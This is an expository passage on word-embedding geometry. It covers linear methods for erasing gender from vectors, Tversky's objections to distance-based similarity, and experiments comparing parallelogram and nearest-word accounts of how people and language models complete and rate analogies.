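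*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) took repeated removal furthest. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, is essentially the same as that of Davis and colleagues, but it was run for 35 rounds on GloVe, using 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after all 35. Removing the offsets of ten hand-picked pairs, by comparison with the ten rounds, left it at 80.7%. After 35 rounds, a measure of the overlap between clusters and gender had also fallen, from 100% to 0.31%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions.

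### One direction can be enough

Two years later, however, a group that included some of the same researchers found that removing a single direction from GloVe vectors lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to almost 50%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) finds this direction by training a linear classifier to predict gender against a projection trained to make the best such classifier fail. After the earlier method removed 20 directions, accuracy was still above chance. Removing up to ten directions derived from word pairs made no significant difference to accuracy.

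In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found a much simpler way to choose the direction. They averaged the vectors of the male-biased words and of the female-biased words separately, then removed the direction from one average to the other. In the two-number example, the averages are (−0.7, −0.7) and (0.7, 0.7), so the diagonal is removed. "Nurse" and "boss" both move to (−0.1, 0.1), and "receptionist" and "captain" both move to (0.1, −0.1), so the words' positions no longer separate the two genders.

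These results are compatible with the earlier finding that many directions predict gender. Suppose male-biased and female-biased words differ by 1, on average, in each of ten numbers. Any one of the ten helps predict gender, and deleting it leaves nine others. But the difference between the averages is a single vector, with a 1 in all ten places, and removing its direction makes the averages equal in all ten numbers. A classifier usually uses a different direction, because it gives more weight to the numbers that best separate individual words. Removing the classifier's direction therefore leaves some of the difference between the averages, which the next classifier can use.

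The direction from "he" to "she" can thus be real without holding all the information about gender. Gonen and Goldberg had labelled the words by their positions on this direction, and after its removal the labels were still predictable from the rest of the vector, which must therefore have encoded the same distinction. The surviving clusters are evidence of this redundancy, but not evidence that gender lacks linear structure, since a single better-chosen linear projection hides gender from linear classifiers.

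The extra directions that iterative projection removes may do little besides disturb the space. Ravfogel and colleagues reported in 2020 that the method raised the correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by removing the difference between averages and then several random directions, so the improvement had nothing to do with gender.

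Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested whether a curved version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' method would work better. For word2vec, the correlation for bias by neighbours was 0.740 before debiasing, 0.675 after the linear version, and between 0.675 and 0.708 after three curved versions. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, which is too generous because both the linear and curved versions left most of the correlation in place. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) points out that Vargas and Cotterell had extended a method whose effectiveness was already in doubt. Their experiment shows only that adding curvature to this method does not help.

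### Equal averages and their limits

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest change to a set of vectors that leaves no covariance between them and a concept. For two labelled groups, the formula shifts each group so that its average equals the overall average. If the labels of new vectors are unknown, the method instead applies the same fixed transformation to every vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a concept with two values, this transformation removes at most one direction, once the space has been rescaled so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

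The version with labels shows why neighbourhoods survive. Every female-biased word moves by the same amount, so the distance between "nurse" and "receptionist" does not change. Male-biased words move closer to them on average, but a word's nearest neighbours are often words from the same field, many of which share its label. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' projection likewise left a correlation of 0.745 for bias by neighbours, about the same as the 0.734 left by 35 rounds of iterative projection.

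Two groups of words can have the same average on a scale and still be distinguishable. If all the words in one group are at 0, and those in the other are at 1, 1, 1 and −3, both averages are 0, but a random word from the second group ranks above one from the first 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about rankings in general. Nonlinear classifiers can also use other differences, such as how widely each group is spread. After the single-direction treatment of 2022, they still predicted gender from GloVe vectors with over 90% accuracy. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to prevent this by using a neural network as the classifier and moving each vector to a point where the network cannot distinguish the groups.

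Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that gender might be unpredictable across biographies from all professions but still predictable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses this by requiring erasure to hold within each category of the task. Other methods try to limit the loss of useful information. SPLINCE, for example, removes the vectors' covariance with the concept while preserving their covariance with whatever they are meant to predict. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the conditions of both LEACE and SPLINCE from a single score based on covariances.

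Researchers have found similar neighbourhoods in models that compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024), after the model was treated to reduce gender bias, "nurse" moved to a different cluster of professions and "hairdresser" and "nanny" moved apart, but "receptionist" and "bookkeeper" kept their relative positions. Receptionists and bookkeepers both work in offices, so the two words would probably be neighbours even in text without stereotypes.

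## Which account better matches human judgements?

The gender experiments tested what the vectors contain, but people's judgements may not follow the same geometry. There is some evidence for both accounts. Distances in HAL modestly predicted how quickly people recognised related words, and the students in Rumelhart and Abrahamson's experiment usually chose the animal nearest the fourth corner of a parallelogram. In both accounts, similarity in the mind is a kind of distance, an idea to which the psychologist Amos Tversky had a well-known objection.

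### Similarity that depends on direction

Any measure of distance has to be symmetric, so a is exactly as far from b as b is from a. It also has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route:

d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c)

If a is near b and b is near c, then a cannot be very far from c.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, tested whether similarity judgements are symmetric, using 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 preferred the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated how similar the first country in each pair was to the second. Their average ratings were reliably higher when the less prominent country came first.

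Tversky explained this by describing things as sets of features instead of points. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

θ × (shared features) − α × (features of a only) + (−β) × (features of b only)

where α is larger than β because people concentrate on the subject of the comparison. Suppose someone knows four features that North Korea and China share, one that only North Korea has and six that only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 2.9. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.1 = 0.9.

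Tversky's case against the triangle inequality was weaker. In his example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He granted that such examples do not strictly refute the inequality, because we cannot infer the lengths of the distances from ratings, and adding a large enough constant to every distance makes any triangle satisfy it.

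The objection is a problem for the claim that distances between vectors model human similarity or memory, as Lund and Burgess hoped. It doesn't affect the proximity account's more basic claim that words used in similar ways have nearby vectors, because sharing contexts is a symmetric relation. Even for human similarity, Tversky thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many situations. His own model predicts it when people judge how similar two things are to each other, rather than how similar one is to the other.

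### Word associations

Association norms allow the same test on thousands of words. *Topics in Semantic Representation* (Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, 2007) used norms collected by asking people for the first word that came to mind after a cue. Of 45,063 associated pairs, 86% were at least ten times as likely in one direction as in the other. "Keg" makes people think of "beer", for example, but the reverse seldom happens.

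The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict any of this by itself. But word frequency explains much of it. In 79% of the lopsided pairs, the more common word was the more likely response. Griffiths and colleagues compared latent semantic analysis with a topic model, which describes each topic as a set of word probabilities and calculates

P(response | cue) = Σ P(response | topic) × P(topic | cue)

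This model predicted the right direction for 80% of the asymmetric pairs, no better than word frequency alone. The asymmetries are therefore a weak reason to prefer topics to vectors, since a vector model could add a preference for common words.

The triangle inequality is harder to avoid. People associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but not "asteroid" with "buckle". A topic model can put "belt" in one topic with "asteroid" and in another with "buckle". A static embedding has only one vector for "belt", and the angle between "asteroid" and "buckle" can't exceed the sum of their angles with "belt". If both cosines with "belt" are 0.9, the cosine between "asteroid" and "buckle" must be at least 0.62. The constraint is much weaker if both are 0.7, because the minimum is then about zero.

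Vectors can therefore avoid most false associations by keeping such words moderately far apart. Griffiths and colleagues found few clear cases in latent semantic analysis where the constraint created a false association. In one of them, "buckle" had the 41st highest cosine with "asteroid" out of 4,470 words, ahead of "tail" and "impact".

Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, replied that a set of vectors is a model of memory, while giving an association also involves choosing among the words that come to mind. They divided the cosine between cue and response by the sum of the cosines between the cue and its closest competitors. In one of their models, "baby" was the 22nd most similar word to "stork", but "stork" was the 9,279th most similar to "baby". "Baby" is therefore a much more likely response to "stork" than "stork" is to "baby".

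With this choice rule, two of the three vector models predicted the direction of asymmetries as well as the topic model did. Latent semantic analysis still did no better than chance, so the rule does not work for every vector space.

Jones and colleagues also doubted that associations can test the triangle inequality. If nobody says "buckle" after "asteroid", the two words may still be somewhat similar. Among 80,212 sets of three words in which people had produced all three associations, the third association tended to be stronger when the first two were stronger, with a correlation of 0.42. However, this analysis leaves out every set like "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle", where the third association is missing, and those sets suggested the violation.

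Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, tried conditional probabilities with word2vec and GloVe:

P(b | a) = exp(a · b) / Σ exp(a · w)

The sum runs over all words w. The numerator is the same in both directions, so any asymmetry comes from the denominator, which is larger for words that have large dot products with many others. The predicted asymmetries correlated with the human ones at 0.48 for GloVe vectors trained on six billion words, but only at 0.20 for word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion. The correlation for the topic model, trained on about eight million words, was 0.49.

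Conditional probabilities did not solve the problem with triangles. When the first two links were very strong in word2vec or GloVe, the third was never weak, although it often is in human associations. Plain co-occurrence frequencies reproduced the human pattern, so the text contains the necessary information. A word can occur often with two others that hardly ever occur together, but its single short vector cannot point in two very different directions.

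### Comparing things in one respect

Many apparent violations arise because people change the basis of a comparison. In an example from William James, a gas flame resembles the moon because both give light, and the moon resembles a ball because both are round. The overall distance between two vectors combines all these respects.

In 2022, Gabriel Grand and colleagues tested a way to separate them, called semantic projection. They took the line between the vectors for words such as "small" and "big" and measured where the vectors for other words fell along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same measurement along the gender direction.

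Suppose a space has two dimensions, size and danger, with "dolphin" at (4, 1), "alligator" at (4, 5) and "mouse" at (1, 1). "Dolphin" is closer to "mouse" (3 units) than to "alligator" (4 units). But projecting the words onto the size direction puts "dolphin" and "alligator" together at 4, with "mouse" at 1. Projecting them onto the danger direction puts "dolphin" and "mouse" together at 1, with "alligator" at 5.

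Grand and colleagues found that such projections recovered people's ratings for various kinds of things and properties. The method resembles Osgood's scales between opposite adjectives, except that the positions come from text instead of raters. Unlike the regressions Burgess and Lund used to predict ratings from HAL, it takes the direction from the words at the two ends of the scale instead of fitting it to the ratings.

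This is good evidence that directions between words are meaningful to people, which a list of nearest neighbours would not show. But it supports a weaker claim than the offset method needs, because ranking animals by size only requires their vectors to fall in roughly the right order along one line.

### Do people compare relations like offsets?

If the arithmetic account is right, people should judge two relations to be similar when their offsets are similar. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten types of relation, with over 5,000 comparisons of word pairs within a type and 925 between types. After excluding inattentive participants, they had data from 665 people, who rated how similar the relations in two pairs were on a scale from 1 to 7. The instructions gave the pairs "kitten, cat" and "chick, chicken" as an example of similar relations.

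The cosine between offsets predicted the ratings best for relations such as "soldier" and "gun", where one word names a person and the other a tool. It failed completely for similar words such as "car" and "auto", opposites such as "old" and "young", and things paired with qualities they lack, such as "fire" and "cold". Straight-line distance, which also takes account of the offsets' lengths, helped with the last two types and worked very well for relations of place and time, such as "library" and "book". No single measure worked for all ten types. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, found that differences in how well the raters agreed do not seem to explain this variation.

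Vector arithmetic predictably fails for similar words, since the offsets between synonyms have no common direction. Nearness represents similarity better than direction does.

Judgements of how similar two relations are also depended on order, which a distance cannot do. Chen and colleagues had people rate the similarity between the relations in two word pairs, shown one after the other, and reversed the order for a second group. The ratings differed significantly between the two orders in about 75 of 500 comparisons, when chance would produce 25. "Angry" and "smile" followed by "exhausted" and "run" got an average of 4.76, because an angry person does not want to smile and an exhausted person does not want to run. In the reverse order the average was 2.36, perhaps because running makes people exhausted but smiling does not make them angry. Only a minority of comparisons were clearly asymmetric,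 but comparing two fixed offsets would give the same result in either order every time.

To test the triangle inequality, they wrote twelve sets of three word pairs. In one set, the pairs were nurse and patient, mother and baby, and frog and tadpole. A nurse looks after a patient as a mother looks after a baby, and a mother is the parent of a baby as a frog is of a tadpole, but a nurse is not the parent of a patient. On average, people rated the analogies between neighbouring pairs 5.44 and 5.43, and those between the first and last pairs 2.99. Offsets in word2vec and GloVe did not show this pattern.

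To turn ratings into distances, Peterson and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. The triangle inequality then requires

s(a, c) ≥ s(a, b) × s(b, c)

The average ratings become 0.74, 0.74 and 0.33. The third similarity is too low, because the inequality requires it to be at least 0.74 × 0.74, or 0.55. Nine of the twelve sets reliably violated the inequality. The result depends on the assumed conversion, because adding 0.5 to every distance would remove the violation in these averages. The researchers wrote the sets to produce violations, so the experiment shows that violations are possible but not how common they are.

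A change of context could explain both effects. "Mother" and "baby" suggest care next to "nurse" and parenthood next to "frog", and one offset between two static vectors cannot represent both relations. Peterson and colleagues accept that a parallelogram model might still work if the vectors changed with context.

### Producing an analogy

Someone who completes an analogy has to think of a word as well as recognise a relation. Peterson and colleagues collected about 30 answers to each of more than 800 questions, such as "answer is to riddle as key is to ?". On average, about half of the participants gave the most common answer. The researchers then ranked every word in a vocabulary of over two million by its closeness to the point the offset method predicts, and again by its closeness to the third word alone ("key").

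Nearness to the third word alone predicted human answers better than the parallelogram did. When the two rules ranked a human answer differently, nearness to the third word ranked it higher 57% of the time with GloVe and 54% with word2vec. The parallelogram was slightly better at finding the most common answer, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the Google analogies, Linzen had found that the parallelogram beat nearness to the third word on every relation. But he counted only exact matches to one correct answer, while Peterson and colleagues tried to predict the full range of people's answers, including poor ones.

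Peterson and colleagues suspected that rushed or confused participants had relied on word similarity because it is easier to judge. A team that included Griffiths later asked whether people are simply not very good at producing analogies. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave 846 of the same problems to six language models and collected 40 answers per problem from each. They used GloVe to rank about 2.2 million words by each rule. They also tested a third rule, which looks near the third word if the first two are closer to each other than the first and third are, and near the second word otherwise. The table gives the share of answers that each rule placed in the top 0.1%, or about 2,200 words:

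| Rule | People's answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 78% | 86% |
| Near the third word | 84% | 89% |
| Near the second or third word | 80% | 85% |

Nearness to the third word is also the best predictor for the models. This makes time pressure a less convincing explanation, since the models were under none. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that good answers usually resemble the third word, as "queen" resembles "king".

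On average, the parallelogram ranked people's answers 27,264 places lower than the third-word rule did, and the models' answers 13,355 places lower. These averages exaggerate the meaningful difference, because an answer in 50,000th place counts ten times as much as one in 5,000th place, though both are complete misses. For the parallelogram, 1% of the answers account for half of the average rank for people and 80% of it for the models.

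Counting from the top of the lists, the parallelogram had found more of people's answers than the third-word rule until rank 33, and more of the models' answers until rank 80. The offset therefore helps to pick out the most likely answers, while the third-word rule makes fewer extreme errors on unusual ones.

### Judging an analogy

Liu and colleagues also had people rate 4,048 completed analogies by how similar the two relations were. Answers from five of the six models were rated higher on average than human answers, but by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models gave some answers that no person had given. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ?", for instance, "shock" got 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", got 5.62.

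They then looked for what predicted the size of the models' advantage from problem to problem. They measured parallelogram fit by the cosine between the two offsets in GloVe. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, so 0.2 means that a one-step increase in the predictor goes with a rating advantage 0.2 steps larger, with the other predictors held constant:

| Difference between the models' and people's answers | All answers | Most frequent answers only |
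|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram fit | 0.205 | 0.189 |
| Similarity to the third word | −0.097 | −0.141 |
| Word frequency | −0.192 | −0.173 |

The models' answers had a larger advantage when they fitted the parallelogram better and when they were rarer words. The advantage was slightly smaller when they were more similar to the third word.

Liu and colleagues collected ratings only for answers that more than one person or model had given, and most of those were already fairly close to the third word. The negative coefficient means that being even closer is no advantage among these answers, not that good answers are far from the third word. "Cats" may be closer to "cat" than "kitten" is, but it is a worse answer to "dog is to puppy as cat is to ?".

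The models' advantage came from the many weaker answers people gave alongside their most frequent one. The most frequent answer made up 85% of the models' responses but only 64% of people's. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, no model was significantly better than people, and two were slightly worse. Parallelogram fit still predicted which of the two answers got the higher rating, so its effect does not depend on people's weaker answers.

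The effect is real but small. Across individual analogies, parallelogram fit had a correlation of 0.19 with ratings, or about 4% of the variation. Liu and colleagues also retrained the space on 123,454 analogies, leaving out word pairs that appeared in the test answers. The share of human answers that the parallelogram ranked first then rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. A related measure of fit, the correlation between ratings and an answer's closeness to the predicted point, rose from 0.16 to 0.24. The improvement suggests that parallelograms capture part of what makes an analogy good, but it required explicit training on relations, which ordinary embeddings do not get.

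Ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. For "diary is to person as biography is to ?", raters preferred "author" to "subject", though the person who writes a diary is also its subject. Liu and colleagues note that people may rate a valid answer lower if it depends on a less obvious reading of the relation.

The difference between producing and judging fits earlier research on human analogies. Molly Petersen (not the Joshua Peterson of the completion experiments) and colleagues describe retrieval (finding a possible match in memory) and mapping (working out which parts correspond). Surface similarity influences what people retrieve, even though they prefer analogies with similar relations. Choosing from a list requires no retrieval, which may be one reason the parallelogram worked so well for Rumelhart and Abrahamson's students, who had only four animals to rank.

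### Representing an analogy

Parallelograms in GloVe can predict which analogies people like even if neither people nor models use them to work out the answer. Liu and colleagues looked for parallelograms inside four of the language models by taking vectors from every fourth layer. Parallelogram fit in GloVe predicted human ratings with a coefficient of 0.193. For the models' vectors for single words, the coefficient was 0.094 in Gemma 3 27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 in the other three. Vectors that the models computed for words within the full analogy predicted the ratings even less well, although context should have helped to select the right meanings.

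The models' own internal vectors therefore explained the quality of their answers less well than GloVe's vectors did. This makes it unlikely that the models simply add and subtract word vectors in the layers that Liu and colleagues examined. They may still represent relations systematically in another form that this test would miss, such as the rotation that links successive months on a circle.

The evidence about people is less direct because it comes entirely from their answers, ratings and reaction times, and different processes can produce the same choices. Someone who picks "queen" might be combining a sense of royalty with a sense of gender, or recalling a familiar phrase, and the answer would complete the parallelogram in both cases.
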